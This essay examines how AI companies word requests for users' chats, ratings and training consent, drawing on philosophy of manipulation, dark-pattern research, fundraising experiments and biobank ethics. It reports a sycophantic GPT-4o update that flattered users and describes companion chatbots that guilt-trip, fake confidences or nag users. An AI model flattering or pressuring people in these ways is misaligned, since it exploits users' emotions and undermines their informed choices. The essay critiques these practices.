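# Appeals to duty, community and science when AI systems ask users for data, feedback or consent

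## Contributions that AI products ask for, and the appeals they use

Companies that develop AI assistants and apps often ask users for ratings of answers, voice recordings, and permission to train on conversations. A *contribution* is anything a user gives an AI developer beyond ordinary use of the product, whether data, feedback, labour, or consent to the use of data. Developers often use *prosocial framing*, which means wording these requests so that agreeing appears to benefit other people or society. This framing can give people a good reason to contribute, but it can also push them into agreeing by making refusal feel selfish. Which of the two happens may depend on facts about the company that the user cannot see.

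### What developers ask for

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, consists of a very large set of numbers. During training, software adjusts those numbers until the model gets good at predicting the next word of a text, and further rounds of training shape how it answers questions. Much of the text comes from the public internet, but OpenAI, in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, also names its users as a source. Requests to users mostly concern six things:

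- Chat logs. Developers train later models on what users typed and what the model replied, and human reviewers read some of the conversations.
- Ratings and comparisons of answers. Developers turn thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, or choices between two answers shown side by side, into scores that steer training or help them decide which version to release.
- Personal details. Developers store facts such as a user's name or interests so that later answers fit that person.
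- Uploaded files. The model processes a document or photo to answer a question about it, and some developers then train on it as well.
- Voice recordings. Developers transcribe the speech so that the model can respond, and may train on the sound itself if the user allows it.
- Consent to longer retention. Developers keep conversations for longer, which gives them more time to train on them.

Users who make one kind of contribution often make others at the same time, and may not realize it. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that when a user clicks thumbs-down on an answer, it may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, feedback from a user who has turned off chat saving includes the last 24 hours of that user's chats, along with uploads and data from connected apps, and Google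 may keep all this for up to three years. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Claude users who allow training also let the company keep their new chats for five years, while the period remains 30 days for everyone else.

Other kinds of data are easier to share separately. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes memory, the feature that stores personal details, and model training as separate settings, so a user can let ChatGPT remember a fact without offering it for training (though the fact may still be used for training if it appears in an ordinary chat). Developers also treat sound more cautiously than text. According to its *Voice Dictation* help page, OpenAI trains on dictated audio only if the user has chosen to share it. Google likewise excludes audio from training by default, but it does not exclude transcripts of spoken conversations, which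 follow the general setting for chats.

### Three appeals, and one request written four ways

A company appeals to duty when it tells users that they ought to help. It appeals to community when it asks them to help people like themselves, and to science when it asks them to help advance knowledge.

These appeals draw on motives for helping that predate chatbots. Skatova and Goulding (2019), in *Psychology of personal data donation*, compare giving data with giving blood and count both as prosocial behaviour, meaning actions meant to benefit other people or society. They review research on the motives for such behaviour: a sense of duty to give back, the wish to avoid guilt, and the "warm glow" that people expect to feel after helping. In experiments they cite, people helped more after researchers had made them feel duty or guilt.

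*Data donation* is the voluntary transfer of personal data for a stated public benefit. Skatova and Goulding use the term more narrowly, for actively consenting to give personal data to research. The recipients in their study were a cancer charity, a university medical school and an unnamed health research organisation or charity. Someone who never noticed an AI product's data setting has not donated data, even if the company collects it. A company that trains an AI product for sale is also a different sort of recipient from a cancer charity.

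Take an invented company that sells subscriptions to a health chatbot. It wants to train its next model on users' chats and then license that model to hospitals and insurers. Contractors will read some of the chats, and the company will keep them for five years instead of 30 days. It could put the request in any of these ways:

| Version | Wording | What the user learns | What the user does not learn |
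|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "May we train our models on your chats? We sell these models to hospitals and insurers. Contractors will read some chats, and we will keep them for five years instead of 30 days. You can stop sharing new chats at any time, but we cannot undo training. The app works the same either way." | What the company will do, who will read the chats, who pays for the result, and what refusing costs | Whether the training would help anyone else |
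| Duty | "Other patients' chats taught this assistant to answer you. Please do your part and share yours." | That earlier users contributed | Who reads the chats and for how long the company keeps them; whether earlier users knew they were contributing |
| Community | "Help people like you. Your chats can bring better answers to others with your condition." | Who might gain | How large the gain is, and whether those people must pay for it; readers and retention |
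| Science | "Help medical knowledge advance. Your chats can teach us what helps patients recover." | A broad purpose | Whether any researcher will study the chats or publish the results; the sale to insurers |

The neutral version contains the most facts, but it leaves out the possible benefit to other patients. If the training would lead to better answers for them, a company that doesn't say so is withholding a reason to agree that the user would want to know.

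The three appeals leave out far more than the neutral text does, but an appeal doesn't have to leave facts out. The company could print the community sentence above the full neutral text. Someone who dislikes the short version should therefore work out whether they object to the appeal or to the missing facts, because adding the facts would fix only the second problem.

Each appeal also depends on a different assumption. The appeal to duty assumes that users owe something to those who came before them, which is doubtful for a customer who already pays a subscription. The appeal to community assumes that more chats from people with a condition lead to better answers for people with that condition, which the company could test. The appeal to science assumes that somebody will use the chats to find something out and then share it. If the company only trains its product on the chats, this appeal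 is close to false.

The wording of the buttons matters too. If the duty version offered the choices "Share my chats" and "No, other patients can manage without me", it would be *confirmshaming*, which means wording the refusal so that choosing it is embarrassing. *Confirmshaming*, an entry in Deceptive Patterns' online catalogue of such designs, describes a seller of first-aid kits that asked visitors in 2018 for permission to send notifications. To refuse, they had to click "No, I don't want to stay alive".

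Confirmshaming is one kind of *dark pattern*, a term the designer Harry Brignull coined in 2010 for design choices that steer users to decisions they would not otherwise make, against their own interests. The OECD's *Dark commercial patterns* (2022) offers regulators a working definition, which covers business practices that "subvert or impair consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice". The definition applies whether or not the designer meant harm, and even if the harm cannot be measured. Researchers whom the OECD cites add that confirmshaming is often not deceptive. The user can read the insulting button, and it may contain no false statement, so a law that forbids only deception could miss it. Philosophers disagree about when making refusal feel wrong or shameful amounts to manipulation.

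### Who benefits, and who can check

There is a serious economic argument for asking people to share data for the sake of others. Economists call something a *public good* if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and nobody can easily be excluded from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. A speech-recognition program that anyone may download for free comes close, and developers build it partly from recordings of people's voices.

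People tend to supply too little of such goods when each considers only their own benefit. If one person's recordings would make the free program worth a hundredth of a cent more to each of its million users, the total gain is $100. If sharing them costs that person a dollar's worth of privacy, users as a group are much better off when the person shares, but a purely self-interested person refuses because their own part of the gain is only a hundredth of a cent. More generally, if each of *n* users gains *b* from a contribution that costs its giver *c*, the problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*. In that range, a company that tells the user about the gain to others is stating a true and relevant fact.

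Who contributes also matters. A program that learned only from young speakers would probably serve older ones badly, however many recordings it had. Asking users to help people like themselves can therefore be justified when the company asks a group whose data it lacks.

Commercial assistants fit this argument less well. A company can exclude people who do not pay, and it decides how much of the improvement reaches users as a better or cheaper product and how much it keeps as profit. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines 28 policy documents from six large American developers and identifies appeals that present training on users' chats as good for both sides but omit the risks to users. It also finds that the developers typically keep business customers' data out of training by default. This is hard to reconcile with an appeal to duty, because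 if using the model created an obligation to share data with it, business customers would have that obligation too. Business confidentiality presumably explains some of the difference, but consumers also tell chatbots confidential things.

The risk to the user is also hard to determine. OpenAI says that its models keep no copies of the text they learn from, but King and colleagues cite research in which language models memorised personal data and repeated it.

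Even a user who trusts the company's intentions can hardly check the promised benefit. It is practically impossible to isolate the effect of any one piece of training data, as King and colleagues note, so nobody can measure *b*. Information about the overall effect is scarce too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, although the two figures are not fully comparable because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies. In 2025, companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models and what effects the models have. A user who wanted to know whether shared chats had helped anyone would need information on at least three of those four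 topics.

Sometimes the company cannot predict the effect of users' feedback either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new training signal. This stage of training uses signals to score the model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in small trials because the users who tried it liked it, but the company began withdrawing it within days. People who had clicked to improve the product had probably helped to make it worse.

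### Where the request appears

The same sentence works differently in a settings menu, on a consent screen and in the chatbot's own conversation.

An opt-in setting is off by default, meaning it stays off unless the user turns it on, and an opt-out setting is on by default. For personal ChatGPT accounts, the switch that permits training is labeled "Improve the model for everyone", and OpenAI leaves it on by default. All six developers that King and colleagues examined appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and most people never change a default. Prosocial wording on an opt-out switch therefore wins nobody's agreement, since the company already proceeds as if users had agreed, and the people most likely to read the label are those who came to turn the switch off. The wording may also matter less than the default. According to the OECD, preselecting a choice can influence people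 as much as, or more than, more aggressive tactics such as toying with their emotions.

A pop-up or consent screen reaches people who would never have opened the settings. Anthropic showed its 2025 request to existing users in a pop-up and to new users during signup. Existing users had to make a choice by 8 October to keep using Claude. A screen like this has room for everything in the neutral version above, and its wording is fixed, so a journalist or regulator can look at what users saw. However, it usually appears when the user is trying to do something else.

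A chatbot can also make the request itself during a conversation. It can ask for a personal detail just after it has been useful, or fit the appeal to an illness the user mentioned a minute earlier. It can use a *reciprocity strategy*, offering sympathy or a story first so that the user feels moved to disclose something in return. Even without an appeal, conversation draws more personal information out of people than a search box does, as King and colleagues point out. There may also be no fixed text to inspect. Two users can receive quite different appeals from the same product, and possibly nobody at the company wrote either one.

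## When a moral appeal counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between giving people reasons and forcing them, but they disagree about what else it involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three groups, which describe manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning, tricking them, or pressuring them. Guilt trips are a hard case for these definitions. Most people would call a guilt trip manipulative, but the target often knows exactly what is happening, and sometimes the guilt is deserved.

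### One sentence in two versions

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she wants to switch off data sharing, and it replies, "If you switch this off, our product will be less safe for children."

In the true version, the company uses shared chats to train a filter that catches messages from adults trying to groom children. The filter misses 20 of every 1,000 such messages, and it missed 21 when the company trained it without the chats of 100,000 users. In the false version, the company trains the filter on other data and uses shared chats only to make the chatbot more entertaining. It knows that the user's choice makes no difference to any child. The user reads the same words in both versions and cannot tell which one she is in.

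### Hidden influence and leading astray

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Someone who receives an argument, an offer or a threat knows what the other person wants and can take that into account. A manipulator influences people without their awareness, or keeps them from noticing by undermining assumptions they can usually rely on. To count as manipulation, the influence must be deliberately hidden and, strictly speaking, must succeed.

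On this account, the false version is manipulation if the user believes it. The true version can also be manipulation, depending on why the company displays it. Susser and colleagues discuss graphic health warnings on cigarette packs. People who see them correctly assume that health officials want to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking, the influence would be hidden even though every warning was accurate. Similarly, a company might want the chats mainly to make its product more entertaining, but mention the filter because it sounds better. The user would then be wrong about why the company displays the message.

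If the company's purpose is what it appears to be, the true version of the appeal is not manipulation on the hidden-influence account, however guilty the user feels. Susser and colleagues accept this consequence for blatant guilt trips in general. In their view, someone who recognises a guilt trip is coerced if they cannot resist it, and persuaded by bad reasons if they can resist it but give in anyway. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, treats guilt trips as a counterexample to this account and concludes that manipulation is only sometimes hidden. Ordinary usage supports Klenk. The hidden-influence account would also exclude most confirmshaming from manipulation, since the user can read the insulting button.

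Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea of leading someone astray. Beliefs, desires and emotions can each fall short of an ideal:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should pay attention to the ones that are relevant to the decision in front of them.
- Desires should match what a person believes she has most reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the situation, and they should make facts stand out only as much as those facts matter.

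An influencer acts manipulatively by trying to move someone away from these ideals as the influencer sees them. An appeal to feeling therefore need not be manipulative. Noggle's example is a speaker who describes starving children in vivid detail so that the listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. This is moral persuasion, even though it works through sadness more than argument.

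On Noggle's account, the false version is manipulation because the company knows that the sentence is false. The true version is also manipulation if the company chose it because users will picture a child they know coming to harm, and so give the risk more weight than the company believes it deserves. It isn't manipulation if the company honestly wants users to see a small risk as small. Noggle also counts some omissions as manipulation, such as when charity scams collect for a good cause without mentioning that much of the money pays for administrators and fund-raisers. A company that talks about children but doesn't mention that contractors will read the chats is doing something similar, if it thinks users would find that relevant.

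Whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own view, so a sincere mistake is not manipulation. If the company's staff believed the false version, they would not be manipulating the user, just as a sincere flat-earther is not lying. Noggle defends this view by arguing that people can obey a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it. He adds that sincere influence can still be wrong for other reasons, such as pushiness or culpable ignorance.

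That is hard to apply when a language model composed the sentence and nobody at the company has read it. Klenk's own definition of manipulation as careless influence is easier to apply here. In a later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, the manipulator disregards whether the method of influence shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. Suppose the company's software tries thousands of sentences and keeps whichever one stops the most users from opting out. The chosen sentence may be true, but its truth played no part in the selection. On the careless-influence account this is manipulation, whichever version the user sees, and the people who set up the software without requiring its sentences to show users a reason are responsible.

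### Pressure and moral blackmail

Other philosophers think of manipulation as pressure too weak to be coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early example from Faden, Beauchamp and King's 1986 history of informed consent. A doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with her. The doctor hides nothing and may have said nothing false, but she has put pressure on the patient by letting him know that refusing would strain their relationship.

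By this standard, whether the sentence about children is true matters less than how hard the chatbot makes it to refuse. Showing the true sentence once, next to a switch that works, puts very little pressure on the user. Repeating it each time she reaches for the switch, or adding that the chatbot had expected better of her, is manipulative even though the sentence is true. A false sentence would pressure her in the same way. The lie is a separate wrong, though it also adds pressure by making refusal seem worse than it is. Most philosophers who write about pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation, so they can condemn the lie on other grounds.

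In a 2003 paper, Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess. Manipulative people go too far in how, when and for what ends they try to influence others. The opposite vice is saying too little, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home without protest. A company whose filter really did depend on shared chats, but which never told users so, would be closer to this second vice. The encyclopedia objects that Baron's description also fits some behaviour that isn't manipulation, such as continuing to offer sound arguments to someone who has asked you to stop.

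In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to bring trickery and pressure under one definition, arguing that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure produces *akrasia*, or acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A user who still thinks she should switch off sharing, but leaves it on to end an unpleasant exchange, fits this description well. According to the encyclopedia, it is not yet clear that all manipulative pressure works this way.

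Keller (2016), *Moral Blackmail and the Family*, describes moral blackmail as a wrongful strategy of arranging someone's circumstances so that it would be morally wrong for them to do anything except what the blackmailer wants. Lai (2024), *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons*, adapts one of Keller's cases. I want to go on holiday without my dog, and you refuse to look after it. I leave the dog on your doorstep anyway, knowing that you believe it is wrong to let a dog die. You now have a real moral obligation to take care of it. The tactic works only on people who care about doing right, so it puts them at a disadvantage for being decent.

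Lai uses the idea of moral blackmail to judge protests in which activists put their bodies in the way. His test is whether the activists make a permissible act wrong or only give another reason to do what was already required. Suppose that abortion is permissible and exporting coal is not. Activists who chain themselves inside an abortion clinic then commit moral blackmail, because the staff can no longer do something permissible without risking injury to someone. Activists who lock themselves to a coal railway do not, because the mining company should already have stopped its trains.

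Moral blackmail reverses the usual ranking of the two versions of the chatbot case, because only the true version could qualify. In the false version, refusing harms nobody and remains permissible, so the company has lied to the user but has not morally blackmailed her. The true version could be moral blackmail if the company could easily have trained the filter on data from paid volunteers, but made it depend on users' chats because people find it hard to refuse when children are at stake. If the filter needs real conversations for technical reasons, the company is only reporting a fact. Even if the company created the dependence deliberately, losing one person's chats might have too little effect to make refusing wrong. If users already had a duty to share their chats, Lai's test would rule out moral blackmail altogether. Bioethicists disagree about whether people have a comparable duty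 to take part in medical research.

Keller (2018) argues in *Fiduciary Duties and Moral Blackmail* that people with special obligations to look after others are particularly vulnerable to moral blackmail, because more of their alternatives are morally unacceptable. A teacher who uses the chatbot with a class would find the sentence about children harder to ignore than most users would, and might well be right to give it more weight.

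| Account | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulation if the company hides what the message is for | Manipulation if the user believes it |
| Leading astray (Noggle) | Manipulation if the company wants the risk to weigh more than it thinks it should, or omits facts it thinks relevant | Manipulation, because the company knows the claim is false |
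| Careless influence (Klenk) | Manipulation if nobody cared whether the sentence gave the user a reason | Manipulation |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | Depends on how hard the chatbot makes it to refuse | Depends on the same thing, though the lie adds to the pressure |
| Moral blackmail (Keller) | Possible if the company arranged for refusal to be wrong | A lie, but not moral blackmail |

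### If the reason is true

A company could reply that all this is too suspicious of moral appeals. If switching off data sharing really does make children less safe, the user has a moral reason to leave it on, and telling people about moral reasons is ordinary persuasion. Guilt may be the right response to such a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists guilt trips among typical manipulative tactics but allows that inducing guilt may not be manipulative when the other person is about to do something seriously immoral. Much moral argument also relies on feeling. For example, few people would call it manipulation to ask someone to imagine being treated the same way. A rule that allowed companies to mention only selfish reasons would be strange and would leave users less informed.

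I think this shows that moral appeals aren't always manipulative. But an appeal that gives a true reason can still be manipulative if it overstates the reason, is badly timed, or is used on someone who can't check it.

A moral appeal can manipulate people by overstating the effect of their choice. In the example, losing 100,000 users' chats causes the filter to miss one more message in every 1,000. If each user contributes equally, one person's departure causes it to miss one more in every 100 million, or one per century for a filter that screens a million such messages a year. "Less safe for children" is literally true of this effect, but most readers will imagine something much larger. The effect still matters, since grooming does terrible harm and some users might hardly mind sharing their chats. Users could reasonably decide either way, but they can't make that judgement unless the company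 gives them the figures.

Noggle illustrates bad timing with a couple who are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack knows that Jill is worried about layoffs at work, and he brings them up so that her anxiety will make her easier to push around, though what he says may be true. A chatbot could do something similar by mentioning child safety just after a user has described how strangers are harassing her son online. Her fear for him would then influence a decision that has almost no effect on him. If the chatbot raised the subject a day later, she would have the same reason and a better chance of judging how strong it is.

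The problem of checking is less straightforward, because people often rely on claims they can't verify. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis isn't being manipulated, but another doctor could examine the patient, and the first would face consequences for making things up. The company in the example holds all the evidence about its filter and benefits if the user agrees. The true and false versions also look identical to her, so unless she has an independent reason to trust the company, her decision doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The company could fix this by publishing its tests or letting outsiders repeat them.

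A company might also admit to some manipulation and argue that children's safety justifies it. Many philosophers accept that manipulation can be justified. The encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. It also describes a view, which Baron defends, that there is always a presumption against manipulation but other considerations can defeat or outweigh it. Such a defence is strongest when no honest method would work. Here the company could state the size of the effect and let people decide, so it would have to show that it had tried this and that children had suffered as a result.

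### How an appeal moves people, and what a chatbot adds

Even a fair appeal works partly by triggering feelings and habits that an unfair one would trigger in the same way. At least five of these feelings and habits matter when a chatbot asks for data.

A guilt appeal draws attention to someone who might come to harm and connects that harm to the user's choice. She imagines refusing and feels guilty in advance. Agreeing removes the guilt at once, whereas working out whether the guilt is warranted takes effort. Once she feels better, she has little reason to do so.

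A chatbot can add apparent feelings of its own to a moral appeal, so that a user who refuses seems to let down the chatbot as well as whoever the appeal is meant to help. In *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024) surveyed 80 smartphone users about times when they disliked how software spoke to them, then studied 11 of them in more depth. Participants objected to software that guilt-tripped them or otherwise played on their emotions, and to software that was pushy or passive-aggressive or acted like a worried parent. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (2026), Hiniker, Chen and colleagues describe how companion chatbots, designed for friendship or romance, beg users for care with lines such as "Don't abandon me". One user said she sometimes clicked a button to replace such a message, and felt bad for having erased it. People often respond socially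 to computers while insisting they know the computer isn't human, so a reminder that the chatbot has no feelings might not help much.

Warm glow, the satisfaction of giving, motivates people through pleasure. The user pictures the people she could help, expects to feel good about helping them, and does feel good when she agrees, long before anyone could know whether her chats helped. A false promise therefore satisfies her as much as a true one, until she learns it was false. A chatbot can thank her immediately, in words chosen for her. If it stores details about her, it can mention her generosity weeks later and let her enjoy it again.

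Reciprocity means returning favours. People who have just been helped often feel indebted, which makes it hard to refuse a request from the helper. Among friends this is usually harmless, since both sides give something up. But a chatbot user may have already paid for the help through a subscription, and the company receives whatever she gives in return. Hiniker and colleagues also found chatbots that imitated the way people become close by exchanging confidences. These chatbots made personal-sounding disclosures, treated users' ordinary remarks as brave admissions, and promised never to judge or tell anyone. A user may feel that she owes some openness in return, although the chatbot risked nothing by "confiding" in her. A chatbot with a stored history can also remind her of everything it has helped her with.

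People like to appear consistent, to themselves as well as to others. Fundraisers can take advantage of this by making a small request first. Someone who agrees to it begins to think of herself as a person who helps, and refusing a bigger request would conflict with that self-image. An AI product might ask for a thumbs-up first, then a short comment, and then permission to train on every chat. A chatbot that remembers the user can go further and quote her own words back to her, perhaps from a conversation about something quite different: "You told me in March that protecting children matters more to you than privacy."

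An appeal can use group identity by naming a group the user belongs to, such as parents or people with diabetes. The user thinks about what a good member of the group would do, perhaps hears that others have already agreed, and starts to feel that refusing would be disloyal. The writer of a printed leaflet has to guess which group readers care about, but a chatbot may have learned this from the conversation and can word its appeal to fit. Susser and colleagues regard this kind of targeting as especially worrying because it lets a manipulator exploit one person's particular weaknesses.

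Software can also repeat a request indefinitely, whereas a person asking for the tenth time usually becomes embarrassed or gives up. Hiniker and colleagues describe general-purpose chatbots that repeatedly praise a user's request, answer it and then offer something further. A chatbot could ask for data just as persistently. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that repeated pressure can wear down people's resistance until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, which would explain how nagging can succeed without offering new reasons.

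Hiniker and colleagues took their examples from interviews with people in romantic relationships with chatbots, the chat histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's exploratory conversations with chatbot characters. The examples show that chatbots do these things, but not how often, or how strongly users react. They are also more about conversation in general than about requests for training data.

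### Donors who would rather not be asked

A request benefits people who agree because they enjoy helping, and harms people who agree because refusing is unpleasant. Counting how many people say yes can't distinguish these cases, but economists have found that giving people a chance to avoid being asked can.

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent fundraisers to more than 7,000 households in towns around Chicago. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the door the day before that gave the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick to decline it. A flyer should make people who like giving more likely to be home, and people who give only because they hate saying no more likely to stay away.

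The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 per cent. When it included the box, giving fell by 28 to 42 per cent, and most of the drop was in donations below $10. Many of the small gifts in an ordinary campaign therefore seem to come from people who would have preferred that nobody knocked. Using a mathematical model of the households' choices, the researchers estimated that the discomfort of refusing was equivalent to losing $3.80 for a charity in the same state and $1.40 for one elsewhere. Once a fundraiser for an in-state charity is at the door, someone who gets no pleasure from giving is better off donating $3 than refusing, but is still $3 worse off than if nobody had come. Adding up such losses and the pleasure of willing donors, the researchers estimated that their campaigns made the households they approached worse off on average. That estimate leaves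 out the good the charities did with the money, and it depends on the model more than the counts of opened doors and donations do.

In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) worked with the Salvation Army, a Christian charity that collects money outside American shops before Christmas. They placed bell ringers, who either stayed silent or asked people to give, at one or both of a supermarket's main entrances. Asking aloud raised donations by more than half, but when only one entrance had a bell ringer, it also led roughly a third of shoppers to use the other.

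The researchers suggest that shoppers avoid the bell ringers because they know a direct request will stir their empathy and make them give. The people who stayed away were therefore not necessarily selfish. Someone can care about a cause, have decided how much to do for it, and still doubt that they will keep to that decision when asked face to face.

A request for data differs from a request for money, and a chatbot may well exert less social pressure than a fundraiser at the door. But if the chatbot makes the request during a conversation, the user can avoid it only by giving up the help she came for, unless the company provides a setting that stops all such requests, like the opt-out box on the fundraiser's flyer. By comparing agreement rates with and without that setting, the company could get a rough idea of how many users had been agreeing mainly because they found it hard to say no.

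## What biobank ethics says about asking people to contribute

Medical researchers were asking people for blood, tissue and health records long before AI companies began asking for chats, so bioethicists have had more time to argue about such requests. The closest comparison is with *biobanks*, which are collections of human biological samples stored for medical research and usually linked to other information about the donors (Giesbertz, Bredenoord and van Delden, 2012, *Inclusion of Residual Tissue in Biobanks*). Some biobanks collect samples specifically for research, while others keep tissue left over from operations and diagnostic tests.

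Biobank recruiters who are open about the terms of donation have little to rely on except goodwill. Donors get very little in return, and any benefit usually comes years later and goes to somebody else. Biobanks also can't tell donors exactly what they are agreeing to, because they store samples partly for studies nobody has thought of yet. In 2006 Euroclot, a study of blood clotting and stroke, asked its Italian participants, all twins, to give extra blood for a biobank. According to Toccaceli, Fagnani and colleagues (2009), in *Research understanding, attitude and awareness towards biobanking*, staff explained that donors would get no immediate benefit, that the future research was undetermined, and that nobody would penalise them for refusing.

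### The case for a duty to take part

If people already have a duty to take part in research, a recruiter who mentions it is only reminding them of something true. The philosopher John Harris is a leading defender of such a duty, and *Free Riders and Pious Sons* (Chan and Harris, 2008) bases it on two principles.

One argument is based on a duty of rescue, a form of beneficence. People who can prevent serious harm to others ought to do so if the burden on them is reasonable given what is at stake. Medical research prevents serious harm, much of it needs human participants, and taking part is often only a small burden. So people who can take part ought to, just as a good swimmer ought to help someone who is drowning nearby.

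The other principle is fairness, which holds that people who willingly accept the benefits of a shared practice should do their part to keep it going. Almost everyone accepts the benefits of medical research, and research needs participants as well as money. On this view, people who take the medicines but always refuse to take part in research are free riders.

In *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research* (2009), Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer agree that people have a duty to participate but reject both arguments for it. They think a general duty to do good would demand far too much, since it would also require people to give away much of their money and to accept serious risks whenever society stood to gain enough. They also think a weaker duty to do some good wouldn't explain why people should help research rather than charities.

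They object to the fairness argument because free riders normally leave other contributors with more to do. If the residents of a street have to pay for a speed hump, a neighbour who doesn't pay increases everyone else's share. But someone who joins a trial today doesn't reduce the burden on the people who joined earlier ones. The same objection applies to the invented health chatbot's appeal to duty, since sharing chats would give nothing back to the patients who shared theirs earlier.

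Schaefer and colleagues put forward a different argument, which uses the economists' idea of a public good:

1. Medical knowledge is a public good once researchers publish it, because anyone can then use it.
2. This knowledge is worth more to each person than taking part in research costs them.
3. Research can't produce enough of it without participants, yet people get the benefit whether or not they take part.
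4. People ought to do their fair share to support important public goods.
5. So people ought to take part in research unless they have a good reason not to.

The same reasoning explains why a driver should replace a worn-out catalytic converter, even though this doesn't make anyone else's repairs cheaper. The duty is *prima facie*, meaning that other considerations, such as a heavy burden or a sincere religious belief, can outweigh it. It also doesn't remove the need for consent. If Robert has often lent Samantha his tools, she may owe it to him to lend him hers, but he still can't take them without asking.

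A third group of arguments starts from *solidarity*, which *What does engagement mean to participants in longitudinal cohort studies?* (Ochieng, Minion and colleagues, 2021) describes as people's willingness to accept burdens to help others. Bioethicists who value solidarity disagree about what it requires. Chadwick and Berg derive from it a duty to help research progress, according to *Is there a duty to participate in digital epidemiology?* (Mittelstadt, Benzler and colleagues, 2018). Prainsack and Buyx deny that research's public benefits create any moral or legal duty to take part, but accept that policies may emphasise those benefits. *Why participating in (certain) scientific research is a moral duty* bases a duty to participate on a hypothetical social contract. Nobody knows what healthcare they will need, so everyone has reason to agree in advance to support the research behind it.

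### Why the duty may not reach a particular request

The philosopher Iain Brassington objected in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research* (2007) that research is only one way of saving lives, and that people already pay for medical progress through taxes, insurance and the price of treatment.

Chan and Harris reply to the first point that a duty doesn't vanish because others compete with it. Someone who misses a research appointment to save a drowning child can go back the next day. Schaefer and colleagues add that a large gift to charity doesn't excuse anyone from recycling. These replies establish at most that research is one duty among many. They don't show that a person with a free afternoon should spend it on research.

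On payment, Chan and Harris say that someone who puts 50p towards a £10 ride is still riding partly at other people's expense. They also point out that money can't meet every need. People who have paid for a lifeguard should still try to save a drowning swimmer if the lifeguard has wandered off. This argument is convincing when participants are scarcer than money, as they often are in medicine. Schaefer and colleagues cite an estimate that if 10 per cent of cancer patients joined trials instead of 5 per cent, a typical study would take about one year instead of four. An organisation that could pay people for what it needs can't make the same argument.

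The hardest objection for recruiters is that a general duty to take part in research doesn't require anyone to join a particular project. Shapshay and Pimple accept that research is an important social good, but in *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, their 2007 reply to Harris, they argue that he has established only an *imperfect* duty, one that lets people choose when, where and how they help. Schaefer and colleagues concede something similar when they compare taking part in research to reviewing papers for journals. Scholars who benefit from the system should review some papers, but they needn't accept every request.

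If this is right, a biobank can tell people that they should help somewhere, but not that it would be wrong to refuse its own request. A chatbot user could fulfil the whole duty by joining a cancer study, and could turn down every AI company that asks.

### What a commercial AI developer would have to show

The public-goods argument can also apply to research by companies. Drug companies sponsor about three-quarters of biomedical research, and Schaefer and colleagues believe that people can have a duty to take part in it. They argue that patents expire, and that until then a patent restricts who may make a drug but not who may know what it does. However, they accept that unpublished results are not a public good.

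What a model learns from users' chats is often closer to an unpublished result. The company usually keeps the model's numbers secret, and this secrecy has no expiry date. For the argument to carry over to an AI developer, at least the following would have to be true:

- Anyone can use what the contributions produce. The company could let people download the trained model for free, or publish what it found in the chats, such as a side effect that many users described. An improvement that only subscribers get wouldn't be enough.
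- The contributions are likely to make a difference, and the company can't get what it needs by paying for it.
- Each user can expect to gain more than the contribution costs, including the risk to privacy.
- Someone independent has checked the risks and the likely value. Schaefer and colleagues rely on ethics committees to do this for medical studies.

The hypothetical health chatbot fails the first condition because its maker wants to license the model to hospitals and insurers. A developer that released a free medical model could meet that condition, but would still have to meet the other three.

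Mittelstadt and colleagues considered whether the duty extends to data that people create on commercial platforms such as social media. They propose eight conditions for such a duty, including that the risk is minimal, contributing takes little effort, and users broadly understand what the data is for. Commercial interests are not sufficient, so nobody would have a duty to help a company target its drug advertisements. They also argue that a duty to create new data is harder to justify than a duty to share existing data, because it places a greater burden on people. In their view, people may well have a duty to let health researchers track infections through their existing posts, but those who don't use social media have no duty to join it and report their symptoms. Even where a duty exists, people should be able to refuse, except perhaps in an overwhelming public health emergency.

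By analogy, a developer would find it easier to defend a duty to share old chats than a duty to rate answers. But chats can reveal far more than ratings, so sharing them might not meet the condition of minimal risk.

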